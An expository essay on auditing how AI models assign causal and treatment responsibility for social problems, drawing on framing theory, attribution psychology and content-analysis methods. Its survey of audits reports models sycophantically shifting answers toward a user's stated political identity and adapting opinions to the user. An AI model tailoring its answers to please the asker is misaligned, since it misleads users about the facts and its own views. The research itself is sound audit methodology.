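# Measuring how language models attribute responsibility for societal problems

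## Responsibility, framing and the auditing of assistants

People who explain a social problem usually say who caused it and who should address it. Communication researchers call this the attribution of responsibility and have measured it in news coverage for decades. Researchers can now study it in AI assistants, meaning language models trained to answer users in conversation, whether accessed through a product or a programming interface. In an audit, a researcher asks an assistant a fixed set of questions and systematically measures the answers.

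Suppose a user asks why rents are so high. One answer might be: "Cities have not allowed enough new homes. Zoning rules and slow permits hold back building while more people want to move in, so councils should legalise apartment blocks and approve them faster." Another might be: "In a tight market landlords can raise rents faster than wages grow, and in some cities large investors have bought up homes. Governments should cap yearly increases and build public housing." An economist could defend every factual claim in both answers for at least some cities. But the first would leave a reader thinking about councils and permits, and the second about landlords and rent caps. A test of accuracy would miss this difference because it comes from which causes and remedies each answer includes.

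### What a frame contains

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A communicator can use framing to define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news. Journalists presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

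The two rent answers define the problem in the same way but differ on its causes and remedies. Neither makes an explicit moral judgement. This is consistent with the scheme, because Entman allows that a frame may lack some of the four functions. He also allows that one sentence may perform several functions and that many sentences perform none.

Omissions matter too, and they are harder to see. Entman describes an American news frame before the 1991 Gulf War that included two remedies for Iraq's aggression, war now or sanctions now with war likely later, but left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Someone counting the remedies in that coverage would have found a real dispute and no sign that an option was missing. Finding the omission requires comparing the coverage with a list of remedies that people could have proposed.

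The most important distinction here comes from the political scientist Shanto Iyengar's *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989). Causal responsibility concerns who or what brought a problem about, while treatment responsibility concerns who has the duty or the power to relieve it. Iyengar had people from Suffolk County, New York, fill in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. On all four issues, their attributions of responsibility affected their opinions independently of partisanship, ideology, information and socioeconomic status. In general, they took a negative view of the agents they held responsible for causing a problem and a positive view of those they held responsible for treating it. A researcher who only counted mentions of "the government" would therefore mix criticism with something close to praise.

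The two kinds of responsibility can fall on the same actor or on different ones. In the first rent answer, local government is both the cause and the remedy, while in the second, landlords and investors are the cause and government is the remedy. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, later argued that the way television news presents a problem changes whom viewers hold responsible. In his account, episodic frames (a particular person or event) draw attention to individuals, while thematic frames (general conditions, trends or policies) do not.

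### Cause, responsibility and blame

An actor can cause a problem without being at fault. If a regional hospital opens in a small town with few flats and recruits four hundred nurses from elsewhere, the nurses will need flats and rents will go up. The hospital is a cause of the higher rents, but hardly anyone would say it had done wrong.

Attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain events, offers several accounts of what separates the two. Weiner (2018) describes causes by three properties: locus (inside or outside the person), stability (lasting or temporary) and controllability. Laziness and illness are both internal explanations of a person's poverty, while discrimination and a lack of jobs are external ones. Blame depends mainly on control, because people typically do not blame anyone for what nobody could have helped. An external cause can still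 be someone's fault. For example, a teacher can be blamed for unfair grading that the student cannot control, because the teacher controls it.

Shaver (1985), in *The Attribution of Causality*, separates the questions of what caused an event, whether anyone is responsible for it, and who is to blame. Blame requires a cause that involves human agency. So an assistant that attributes rents to "supply and demand" names a cause but gives the user nobody to blame, even though people wrote the zoning rules and set the rents.

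*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as the result of a sequence of judgments. An observer who notices an event that violates a norm asks whether a person or group caused it and, if so, whether they did it intentionally. If they did, blame depends on whether their reasons justify the act; if not, it depends on whether they had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. The hospital did not set out to raise rents and had no evident duty to prevent the rise, so on this account it would not be blamed. If it had won its planning permission by promising to build staff flats, had the money, and never built them, most people would blame it, although its causal role would look much the same.

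Malle and colleagues leave the word "responsibility" out of their model because they find it "hopelessly equivocal". Researchers have used it to mean causation, foreknowledge, intention, obligation and blame. Some experimenters told participants that responsibility meant being worthy of blame, and others told them that blame meant being morally responsible. Iyengar's distinction between causal and treatment responsibility clears up part of the confusion, but "treatment responsibility" can still mean either a duty to act ("the council should cap rents") or only the ability to act ("the council could cap rents").

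Ordinary people seem to distinguish between control, responsibility and blame. In *Attributions for Serious Illness*, Mantler, Schellenberg and Page (2003) gave 222 students a short story about William, a man with HIV or lung cancer, and asked them to rate four statements for each concept. The statements included that the illness was under William's personal control, that he was "responsible" for it and that he was "to blame" for it. On scales running from 4 to 28, control averaged 14.68, responsibility 12.80 and blame 10.25. This order fits the theories, but Mantler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which blame equalled or exceeded responsibility, depending on the condition or offence. Some of the gap may also come from the wording of the statements, since the blame scale asked whether William deserved what happened to him, which is a harsh thing to agree with.

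Researchers have begun asking language models the same separate questions. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on stories with several actors. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader chooses the one where workers are cleaning. He and a soldier know the workers are there, but the general does not. The model must rate each man's responsibility and then his blame as high, medium, low or none. Most models matched the human label more often for responsibility than for blame.

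Stories like this involve a few people and one bad outcome. High rents, by contrast, have thousands of contributors, most of whom never intended the result, and no single moment when things went wrong. Researchers can still use the psychological theories to decide what to look for in a text (intention, duty, the ability to have acted otherwise), but an answer about rents will often leave most of these factors unstated.

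### How a content analysis runs

Communication researchers use content analysis to turn a large body of text into counts. A researcher who wants to know whom newspapers hold responsible for high rents might start with a sample, such as every article on the subject that five national papers published in a year, or a random selection of those articles if there are too many to read.

The researcher then chooses the unit, the stretch of text that coders will classify as one item. It could be a whole article or a paragraph, but the smallest useful unit here is the attribution statement, a passage that links one actor or condition to causing or treating one problem. "Landlords have pushed up rents and the council should step in" contains two, a causal one about landlords and a treatment one about the council.

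The codebook contains the rules coders use to assign categories to text. Listing the actors is easy, but the rules also have to settle awkward cases, such as whether "investors" belong with landlords, or whether "rents rose after the council blocked the scheme" should be coded as a causal claim or only a sequence of events. Coders learn the rules on practice texts. Then at least two of them code the same material independently, and the researcher checks how often they agree. If they disagree too much, the researcher rewrites the rules and repeats the test.

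Yu and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their stories. Two psychology experts independently judged each actor's responsibility and blame, and they chose exactly the same level 86.8% of the time. The researchers then removed every question on which the two differed. That makes sense for a benchmark, which needs an answer key, but a content analyst who did the same would lose the passages where the attribution is ambiguous, and those may be a large part of what newspapers print.

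Once the coders agree closely enough, they code the whole sample and the researcher counts how many causal statements name each party. For example, of 420 causal statements, 180 might name landlords and 95 might name local councils. The researcher can then compare those shares between newspapers or years.

Entman complained that at this last step coders often just count messages as though all were equally salient. A landlord in the headline then counts the same as a landlord in the nineteenth paragraph. Recording position and repetition helps, but it doesn't fully capture salience, which also depends on the reader. A single remark in an obscure part of a text can stand out if it fits what the reader already believes.

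### What changes when the text comes from an assistant

Coders in different cities or decades can work from the same printed article because its text doesn't change. An assistant produces text only when prompted, so the researcher has to generate the sample as well as code it.

Developers train an assistant in two broad stages. The first, on a very large body of text, produces a base model, which continues a passage with words that are likely to come next. The second, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant by teaching it to answer questions, take a certain tone, and decline or hedge in certain cases. Either stage could affect whom the assistant blames for high rents. The training text contains many arguments about landlords and zoning, and post-training may favour some ways of answering over others. Counting the finished assistant's answers cannot show which stage produced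 a pattern in them.

Answers also vary between runs. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one of the likelier candidates at random. If "zoning" comes up early where "landlords" might have, the rest of the answer tends to stay consistent with it. Two people who ask the same question could therefore receive the two different answers about rents given above. Because each answer is only one sample, the researcher has to decide how many to collect, from which version of the model and with what settings.

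The wording of an audit question may affect the assistant's answer, a problem that does not arise when researchers analyze published newspaper articles. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) reviews evidence of such effects in surveys of people. In the mid-1970s, between 44 and 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22 percent would "forbid" it. The order of questions also matters. In another survey, 36 percent would let Communist reporters into the United States, but the figure was 73 percent among those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into a country like Russia. Assistants might be more or less sensitive than people to these effects, but the results are reason enough not to base an audit on one wording. "Why do landlords charge so much?" already implies that landlords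 are responsible, and earlier messages in a conversation may influence an answer as the earlier survey question did.

Druckman also distinguishes frames in communication, which are the words and emphases a speaker uses, from frames in thought, which are a person's own understanding of a situation. An audit of answers measures frames in communication. Measuring anything like frames in thought requires other tools. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of five open models and could often recover whether an actor in a story had acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. Accuracy approached 90 percent in three of the models, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is evidence that the models encode these distinctions, but it does not show which actors they will name when a user asks about rents.

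### Reliability and validity

Any score from such a procedure should be reliable and valid. It is reliable to the degree that repeated or independent coding gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it measures what the researcher says it measures.

The reliability of coding is easy to misjudge when an assistant's answers vary. If an assistant holds landlords responsible on Monday and councils on Tuesday, and every coder records both answers correctly, the coding is reliable and the assistant is variable. A researcher who collects one answer a day and has one person code it once cannot tell whether a change in the codes comes from the assistant or from a coding error.

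A score can also be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. A program that counts the word "landlord" will return the same number every time, but it will count "landlords are not the main reason" as blaming landlords. An easier mistake to make is to count causal statements and report the total as a measure of blame, which would treat the hospital with its four hundred nurses as blameworthy. Psychologists have made similar errors with far simpler material. Mantler and colleagues list studies that measured "responsibility" with items about control and blame, and others that treated all three concepts as one.

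Coders can apply the newspaper method to an assistant's paragraph about rents as easily as to a journalist's, recording whom it blames and which remedies it emphasizes. But the assistant wrote that paragraph in response to a question a researcher chose, and it might have blamed someone or something else if asked a different question, or the same one again.

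## Choosing the questions put to the assistant

The list of questions in an audit serves the same purpose as the list of newspapers in a study of the press. The companies that run assistants have records of what users asked and what they were told, but outside researchers can rarely see these records and have to draw up their own list. A list made up of "who is to blame" questions misrepresents how often an assistant blames anyone, just as a sample without tabloids misrepresents the press.

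### Four ways of asking about rents

The question "Who is to blame for high rents?" assumes that somebody is at fault, and the word "who" calls for a person or an organisation. An assistant that replies "landlords and the council" may therefore only be following the grammar of the question. It would have to reject the premise to say that people are moving to the city faster than anyone could build, and that this is nobody's fault. Answers to this wording can show whom an assistant blames when asked to name a culprit, but not how readily it blames people unprompted.

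"What causes high rents?" doesn't assume that anyone is at fault. It still assumes that rents are high, and the word "what" favours answers about conditions, such as a shortage of flats or cheap mortgages, over answers about people. The question also doesn't ask for a remedy. If the answer includes one anyway, that is informative, but if it doesn't, the researcher learns nothing about treatment responsibility.

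The question "What should be done about high rents?" implies that the problem needs relieving and that someone can relieve it, but the assistant doesn't have to say who. It can answer that the city needs more homes without saying whether councils, developers or the national government should provide them. Changing the question to "Who should do something about high rents?" forces the assistant to name an actor, as the blame question does.

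A writing request, such as "write a blog post about high rents", assumes the least about causes and remedies. The assistant has to decide which ones to raise, which is close to what Entman meant by selection. But the answer will also follow the conventions of the genre requested. An angry opinion column needs a culprit, unlike an encyclopaedia entry, so researchers will measure more blame if many of their requests are for opinion columns.

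Researchers who use all four wordings in an audit should report the results for each separately, because an average depends mostly on how many questions of each wording they included. The results may also depend on whether the user asks about rents in general or about their own rent.

### Building a question set from real requests

Questions that researchers make up tend to sound like researchers wrote them, so one alternative is to start from what people type. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) collected 1.77 million opening messages from five datasets of real conversations with chatbots. They kept the English messages and discarded those plainly about other subjects, such as programming, which left about 408,000. They then used GPT-4, which they had checked against 1,000 messages labelled by hand, to pick out about 32,000 that touched on political issues. Software sorted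 these into 396 clusters of similar messages. The researchers reviewed the clusters, removed spam and other unusable groups, and wrote down one issue for each of the 212 that remained.

The other half of each prompt came from the 8,700 political messages that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the topic of each message with a blank and kept the original spelling, so one template reads "write me a poeem about ___". This produced 3,916 different templates. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), which gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts in the current version, published in a journal in April 2026. In their own experiments, Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates, or 636,000 prompts, on ten models.

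With the neutral wordings, each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on 70 percent or more of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the stance was for or against rather than balanced. These models are now old. The method of building the prompts is less dated, but an audit of attributions would have to change some of it.

The main change for an attribution audit is to fill the template's blank with a problem, such as "homelessness", and see which remedies the model proposes. "Helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", which are among the issues that GPT-4o-mini wrote about most favourably, are already remedies, and few writers, human or otherwise, would argue against helping the homeless. The audit should also restore some of the slant that the students removed. They reduced a request for a positive poem about Donald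 Trump's indictment, including an insulting line, to the template about the "poeem". Removing the slant lets the researcher control it, but real users do ask slanted questions, such as why greedy landlords are allowed to charge so much.

In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) set out to measure a less visible problem with templates. He wrote 2,700 prompts on six topics by filling in templates and had Claude Opus 4.8 write another 2,700 modelled on real messages. Both sets contained requests for written text, for information and for the assistant's opinion. GPT 5.4 mini answered all of them, and three other models rated how far each answer leaned, from −2 to +2. For supposedly neutral requests for information about climate change, the average lean towards urgent action was 1.63 with templates and 0.39 with the generated prompts.

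Chalkidis traces most of this gap to the phrase that filled the blank, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that a response is needed. He had already dropped a version containing "the severity of", which had made the answers even more lopsided. In 14 of the 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, the answers to templates lay further from neutral in the direction of the phrase. But climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85 percent of the total difference, and the two methods agreed almost exactly on requests for information about immigration.

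It is harder to say which method comes closer to what users get. Three people ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. They placed the generated prompts level with the real ones and the templates lower. But the real messages were too few and too one-sided for Chalkidis to run the same measurement on them, so nobody knows what lean they would have produced. Chat logs also go out of date quickly. The ones he used contained only four messages about Iran's recent conflict with the United States and Israel.

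Two other results matter for choosing between the four wordings about rents. When a writing request favored one side, GPT 5.4 mini's answer usually did too, and Chalkidis concludes that such requests mostly measure compliance. Information and opinion requests influenced its answers much less. Two annotators who sorted real messages by purpose also found information and opinion requests hard to tell apart. Their agreement with the intended label was 0.97 for writing requests, 0.40 for information and 0.27 for opinion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They tended to read questions that call for a value judgment as questions of fact. "Who is to blame for high rents?" is a question of this kind, and an assistant may well answer it as a question of fact too.

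### Neutral wordings that lean

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted IssueBench to the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from popular online voting guides, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 translated templates in three wordings. Each of six models received 24,717 prompts in Swedish, for a total of 148,302.

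Bruinsma and colleagues' example of the neutral wording is a request for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is already a request for an essay in favour. The positive wording adds that this is a good idea, and the negative wording adds that it is a bad idea. With the neutral wording, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 wrote texts entirely in favour for most templates on 50 proposals, while the GPT model mostly wrote balanced texts on 77. The researchers caution that the wording and choice of proposals may explain why opposition was so rare.

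Scores on two proposals suggest how strongly a prompt can pull models toward arguing for whatever it proposes. On a scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, as the Sweden Democrats and Christian Democrats want to do. A person might hold both views, but the prompt's influence is a simpler explanation. A single model assigned the scores, and the human check of its work is not yet complete.

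Depending on the model, 83 to 93 percent of texts followed the slant of the positive wording, and 97 to 99 percent followed that of the negative wording. Wording can therefore steer these models in either direction, and a wording meant to be neutral will steer them a little if it leans.

Slanted questions about rents would have to name culprits, such as "Why have landlords pushed rents so high?" and "Why have planning rules pushed rents so high?" If an assistant accepts the first premise and corrects the second, the difference is evidence of its views. With only one slanted question, a researcher could not tell whether the assistant accepted the premise out of agreement or politeness.

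### Who seems to be asking

Even when a question is well balanced, a model's answer may depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, kept the questions fixed and changed only what the asker said about themselves. Sycophancy here means adapting an answer to what the user seems to want to hear.

The study used three instruments: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on a left–right and a social axis; 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz; and 1,540 questions from Pew's national survey panel, for which Democrats' and Republicans' answers were known. Six models from five developers, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first answered every question with no information about the asker. In a second phase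 with six conditions, they answered both quizzes again, along with the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most. In one condition the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and in another the asker identified as a progressive Democrat. The two phases produced 30,990 responses.

For the survey questions, Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far a model's answer lay from each party's answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far they would move. Suppose a question has four ordered options and a model picks the first. If Democrats split 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent across the options, the distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7 steps. If Republicans split 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, it is 2.0 steps. Dividing by the largest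 possible distance, 3, gives 0.23 and 0.67, so the model is closer to the Democrats on this question.

All six models leaned left on all three instruments when they had no information about the asker. The table shows the results for the 500 partisan questions and for a follow-up on the 30 most partisan ones, in which the models also had to identify which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| What the asker said | Items on which the answer was closer to Democrats (range over six models) | Models thought the asker wanted the Democrat-coded answer |
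|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction moved the answers 0.081 closer to Republicans on average, and the progressive one moved them 0.010 closer to Democrats, so the rightward movement was about eight times as large. Part of the difference arises because a model that already agrees with Democrats on three items out of four can't move much further left. The ratio is smaller when measured in shares of items, with a leftward shift of 10 to 17 percentage points and a rightward shift of 28 to 62.

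The big shift may have a less interesting explanation, which is that the models took "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel grant that this probably plays some part, but they argue that it isn't the full explanation because the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). That argument is weak, because the same pattern would appear if all six models had simply followed such an instruction and ended up in about the same place.

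The guesses about the asker are better evidence, because they show that the models treated even a bare question as coming from someone with expectations. In a separate set of 353 open replies, 94 percent described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. These replies do not establish that the guess causes the left lean. On the 30 most partisan questions, askers who introduced themselves as a retiree or an ordinary American shifted the answers rightward by only about 0.03, and a student doing homework made no difference, while the conservative Republican shifted them by 0.47. If the models leaned left mainly to please an imagined academic, a retiree should have made more of a difference. The study shows that the models respond strongly to a stated conservative identity, but it does not establish how much of the default lean is a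 response to the auditor.

All of these were multiple-choice questions from American surveys and quizzes. We don't know whether an assistant would also change whom it blames when writing a paragraph of free text. The effect could easily be weaker, because the assistant could blame landlords, councils and interest rates together instead of having to choose one answer.

A test could use twenty problems for which surveys have recorded whom Democrats and Republicans hold responsible. The researcher would ask "Why are rents so high?" and similar questions about the other problems under five conditions: no introduction, "I'm a conservative Republican", "I'm a progressive Democrat", "I'm retired", and an explicit instruction to answer as a conservative Republican would. The researcher could then compare the effect of the instruction with the effect of a self-description alone. The researcher would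 also ask the same questions in closed form, with a list of culprits to choose from. Before the answers are coded, someone would delete remarks such as "as a conservative, you may feel", because coders who can guess the condition may find what they expect.

If the shift carries over to free text, the actors that Republicans blame should take up a larger share of the causal statements when the asker is a Republican, and likewise for Democrats. If only the closed answers shift, the finding applies mostly to the multiple-choice format. The assistant might also give every asker the same causes in a different order, so the coders should record which cause comes first.

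### Conversations and refusals

Users usually reveal their views as they talk rather than announcing their party before asking a question. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) scripted 7,500 conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and three models with downloadable weights, from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. In most conversations, the user revealed a randomly assigned view over seven messages, then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a clear answer. In the rest, the user asked the question without first revealing a view.

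Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal whenever the system declined to give its own view, even if it described both sides at length. On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7 percent of the time and the other five systems between 76 and 100 percent. Google's Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. On pizza, all six systems adjusted their opinion to the user's. They were evidently able to adapt, but something in their training or instructions usually kept most of them from giving a view on abortion.

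An auditor who discards refusals would miss nearly all of this. Three very different systems can all average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10: one that refuses everyone and is scored 5 for it, one that gives everyone the same balanced answer, and one that tells each side what it wants to hear. The few answers left after discarding refusals can also mislead. Claude took a scorable position on abortion only 65 times, and in those answers its position moved 0.30 points towards the user's side for each step on a five-step scale of views. When Timoneda filled in the refused answers with the most extreme values possible, the estimate could be anything from −2.55 to +2.59, so the 65 answers alone can't show whether Claude leans towards its users or away from them.

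The definition of refusal matters as much as the decision to count it. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded a refusal only when a model avoided the writing task, and found a refusal rate of 0.9 percent. Timoneda's figures differ partly because of the topics and tasks, and partly because a both-sides answer was treated as a refusal. Neither rule suits a question about rents, where an answer such as "economists point to zoning, landlords point to interest rates" expresses no view of its own but gives the user two possible causes. A codebook for attributions needs separate categories for answers that decline the topic, answers that list causes but decline to assign blame, and empty replies. Bruinsma and colleagues found 1,952 empty replies, nearly all from DeepSeek and mostly because the model had used up its length allowance before it wrote any visible text.

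### Language, instructions, search and updates

The same question can get different answers depending on where and how the user asks it, and language is one of the larger influences. Timoneda cites work by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared models in two languages on American and Chinese issues and concluded that measurements of political bias have to be specific to a language and a context. An English audit therefore supports claims only about English answers. Translating the questions can also change their meaning, because a phrase that is neutral in one language may carry a presupposition in another.

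System instructions are text that a provider or an app developer places before the user's message, out of the user's sight, to tell the model how to behave. Törnberg and Schimmel sent their questions through a programming interface without system instructions. This makes the models easier to compare, but most consumer products have such instructions. Products may also switch models. When Chalkidis collected his answers, free users of ChatGPT got GPT 5.4 mini when traffic was heavy or when they had reached their limit for the main model.

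Some refusals come from the product and would not appear through a programming interface. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) studied how Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini handled questions about the 2024 European and American elections in ten languages. Copilot's web page showed signs of a separate layer, added in May 2024, that replaced answers about elections with a stock message. The researchers kept the browser settings and the computer's apparent location constant so that their automated tests would be comparable.

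Location matters more when an assistant searches the web before answering. Its explanation of high rents, for example, may depend on which articles the search returned that day in that country, and the assistant can repeat a newspaper's attribution of responsibility to the user. An audit should run its questions with search on and off and save the pages the assistant cites, so that a change in the news isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant.

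Researchers can't vary everything. Twenty problems, four wordings, three kinds of asker, two languages, and search on or off make 960 combinations per model, before any repeated sampling. It seems sensible to vary the conditions that differ most among the users of interest, hold the rest constant, and record their values.

Researchers cannot control when providers update models and system instructions, and providers sometimes do so without notice and under an unchanged name. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. Bruinsma and colleagues saved the date of every response and the exact model identifier returned with it, because some of the names they had requested can point to different models at different times.

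The answers might reveal a change in the system instructions, which an identifier won't show. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test to detect such changes. The researcher asks a fixed set of questions several times, and later asks them again. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the numbers for each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times, repeating the comparison after each shuffle. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce batches at least as different as the originals, the test reports a change.

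Kröger and Barkett tried this on pairs of batches. For most pairs, they added a religious belief or a conspiracy theory to the system instructions, and they left the rest unchanged. The test was right in 95 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of belief, even when they instructed the model not to mention the conspiracy theory. They did not try the test on an update to the model itself, but because it uses only the model's answers, it should in principle detect an update that changes them.

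An auditor could run such a check at the start and end of data collection, or every week in a longer study. At a 5 percent threshold, a year of weekly checks would produce two or three false alarms even if nothing had changed. The test compares overall meaning, so a real alarm doesn't show whether landlords or councils now get more of the blame. The auditor has to code the new answers to find out.

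## Coding causes, culprits and remedies

Before coding an answer, a researcher has to decide how much of it to judge at once. Some communication researchers ask yes/no questions about a whole news story. Others sort the causes and solutions it mentions into broad levels, such as "individual" and "societal", or pick out every passage in which somebody holds somebody else responsible. Smaller units take longer to code but preserve more detail about who is said to have done what.

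### Yes/no questions about a whole story

A widely used set of questions comes from Semetko and Valkenburg (2000), in *Framing European Politics*. They collected 2,601 newspaper and 1,522 television stories from Dutch national media in May and June 1997, around a summit of European leaders in Amsterdam. For the analysis of frames they kept stories that mentioned Dutch or European politics or dealt with European integration, drugs, crime or immigration. That left 2,212 newspaper and 451 television stories. Coders answered 20 yes/no questions about each one, and five of the questions concerned responsibility. They asked whether the story suggested that:

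- some level of government could relieve the problem
- some level of government was responsible for it
- an individual or a group in society was responsible for it
- there was a solution
- the problem needed urgent action

Semetko and Valkenburg dropped the urgency question from the final scale because it was only loosely related to the other four. They reversed the scoring of the question about individuals and groups, so that "no" counted as 1, and averaged the four answers. A high score therefore means a story held government responsible. Stories about Europe averaged 0.60 and stories about crime 0.13.

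Coders can answer such questions quickly and seldom disagree, but the average hides information that an audit needs, such as whether an answer blames the government for a problem or looks to it for a remedy. Suppose an assistant tells a user that landlords have pushed up rents and that the government should cap rents. This answer gets 1 for saying that the government can help, 1 for offering a solution and 0 on the other two questions, so it scores 0.5. An answer that holds the government responsible for high rents and proposes nothing also scores 0.5, because it gets 1 for holding the government responsible and 1 for not holding any individual or group responsible.

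The reversed question also means that an answer naming no cause and no remedy scores 0.25, which is more than the crime stories averaged. An answer that holds landlords responsible and says nothing more scores 0, even though 0 is supposed to mean that the responsibility frame is absent.

Reporting the four questions separately would solve most of this, but it would still miss actors that none of the questions mention. Semetko and Valkenburg acknowledge that researchers who define frames in advance may overlook other frames, and their questions can't distinguish landlords from tenants or city councils from national governments.

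### Individual, network and societal lists

Researchers who study health coverage usually ask at which level a story places causes and solutions. In *Mut zur Lücke*, Reifegerste, Wiedicke and colleagues (2021) tabulated 56 content analyses published between 2004 and 2019, which they had gathered for *A systematic review of responsibility frames and their effects* (Temmann, Wiedicke and colleagues, 2021). Of these, 55 coded the societal level (such as laws, the health system and state prevention programmes), 53 coded the individual level (such as genes, diet and stress), and only 8 coded the social network (family support, the influence of friends, and role models).

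Researchers who have no category for the network have to code families as either individual or societal. According to Reifegerste and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues counted family, school and workplace as societal factors in coverage of depression. Mello and Tan counted responsibility assigned to mothers as individual in coverage of children's health, and Kim and Willis did the same with bad role models and self-help groups in coverage of obesity. A newspaper that often blamed parents could therefore appear to stress society in one study and the individual in another.

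Coders do find the missing level, the social network, when they look for it. *Framing Depression* (Wiedicke, Reifegerste and colleagues, 2022) coded 755 items from German print and online news and found responsibility assigned to individuals, social networks and society, and to interactions between the three.

The larger difficulty for an audit of assistants is that the societal level covers so many different causes and actors. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) studied whom the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* held responsible for creating and solving the ethical problems of generative AI, and found more societal attributions than individual ones. A count at that level cannot show whether the newspapers wanted legislators, regulators or courts to act. In answers about high rents, a coder could reasonably classify zoning rules, investors' purchases and interest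 rates all as "societal". An assistant that always blamed zoning and one that always blamed investors would then get identical scores.

Lists of levels are more useful for comparing causes with remedies. Islam and Fitzgerald (2016), in *Indigenous obesity in the news*, coded 38 Australian newspaper articles about obesity among Indigenous people. Only 17 gave a cause, and in 12 of those the cause was structural, such as poverty or poor access to fresh food. The 22 articles that offered a solution divided almost evenly between structural, individual and mixed solutions. Islam and Fitzgerald conclude that individual solutions were over-represented, given the causes. They add that many structural solutions were community programmes meant to change people's habits.

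However, this comparison uses totals, so the articles that blamed poverty may not be the ones that recommended exercise. Coders have to link causes and remedies within each text to show that it names one cause but recommends a remedy for another.

### Who holds whom responsible

Gerhards, Offerhaus and Roose (2005), in *Die Europäische Union und die massenmediale Attribution von Verantwortung*, describe a problem with many possible culprits. From January 2005, a European directive allowed German cities to exceed the limit for fine dust no more than 35 times a year, and Munich soon exceeded it more often than that. People could blame drivers for driving too much, cities for managing traffic badly, the German parliament for how it had put the directive into law, the national government for not preventing it, or the European Commission. All of them had contributed in some way, so singling out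 one was a matter of interpretation. Gerhards and his colleagues wanted to record which one speakers chose.

*Die öffentliche Zuschreibung von Verantwortung* ("The public attribution of responsibility", 2007) sets out the finished method. Coders identify who makes the attribution (the sender), who is held responsible (the addressee) and the issue. In one coded article, Germany's economics minister complains that the European Commission is unsettling the mobile phone market by planning to regulate it. The minister is the sender, the Commission is the addressee and the regulation is the issue.

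Coders then record whether the attribution is causal or concerns who should solve the problem, and whether the sender assigns or rejects responsibility. Causal attributions can be about the past or the future. The evaluation can be positive, negative or mixed, so the method also captures credit for successes. A new statement starts whenever the sender, the addressee or the issue changes, regardless of sentence boundaries.

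Five coders trained for a month and then spent about a year coding 4,816 articles from two German and two British newspapers. They found 6,802 statements, or 1.4 per article. Gerhards and colleagues attribute the low number partly to their coding rules, which excluded every statement that lacked a clear sender, addressee, issue or evaluation. For example, the article about mobile phones also reported that the competition commissioner, Mario Monti, wanted to regulate the market across Europe, but the coders left this out because the passage contained no clear evaluation.

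About 93 percent of the statements were causal and 7 percent concerned who should solve a problem. These proportions are a poor benchmark for an assistant because its answers depend on what the auditor asks. The proportions also depend on the subject. In *Looking for the Way Out*, Roose, Sommer and Kousis (2020) studied treatment responsibility, or who should provide remedies, in the Eurozone crisis, when that question was in dispute and Germany was an obvious candidate.

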